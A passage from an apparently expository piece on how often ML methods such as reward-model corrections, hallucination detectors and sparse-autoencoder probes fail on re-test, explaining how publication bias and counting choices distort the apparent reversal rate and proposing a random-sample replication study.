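By a strict count, three of the six comparisons are reversals. We can't infer a general reversal rate of 50% from this, because these comparisons are well known largely for their surprising results, so reversals are overrepresented among them.

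Selective publication produces the same distortion across the whole literature. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers re-test 100 methods and 20 fail. Failures seem more interesting than confirmations, so half of the 20 failures are published but only 5% of the 80 confirmations. The literature then contains 10 reversals and 4 confirmations, an apparent reversal rate of 71% when the true rate is 20%.

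The original papers are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to publish a method when it beats its baseline, and methods that got lucky are more likely to do so, so published leads will shrink on average even in a fair re-test. This raises the true rate of reversals among published claims, and the preference for publishing surprising replications raises the apparent rate further. Researchers lower the true rate when they drop a method after finding that a simple baseline beats it, because those failures never become published claims.

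The failure rate also depends on what is counted. Lamparth's team re-tested two corrections with five reward models each. Both corrections failed with at least one model, but the length-controlled win rate clearly fell in only three of the ten tests. The same experiment therefore gives a failure rate of 100% if we count corrections and 30% if we count tests. The survey's figure depends on a similar choice. If a failure means that quality falls in at least one setting, five of 30 is only a minimum, because most of the other papers tried few settings. The true figure for those 30 papers could be anywhere from 17% to 100%.

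Other counts measure different things, so averaging them with the survey's would produce a number with no clear meaning. Hallucination detectors did worse in 28 of 36 cells, but the cells share two language models and a single change of evaluator, so they are far from 36 independent replications. A sparse-autoencoder probe was the best choice on validation data for 14 of 113 datasets, but this count covers one method on many tasks.

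Reversals have turned up in preference training, data selection, interpretability and the detection of false answers. Several came from checks that the original researchers could have run, such as giving the baseline the better teacher's answers. Estimating how often reversals occur would require someone to draw papers at random from all those that claim an improvement, choose the baselines and evaluators in advance, and publish every result. If the true rate were around 30%, about 80 papers would be enough to estimate it to within 10 percentage points.
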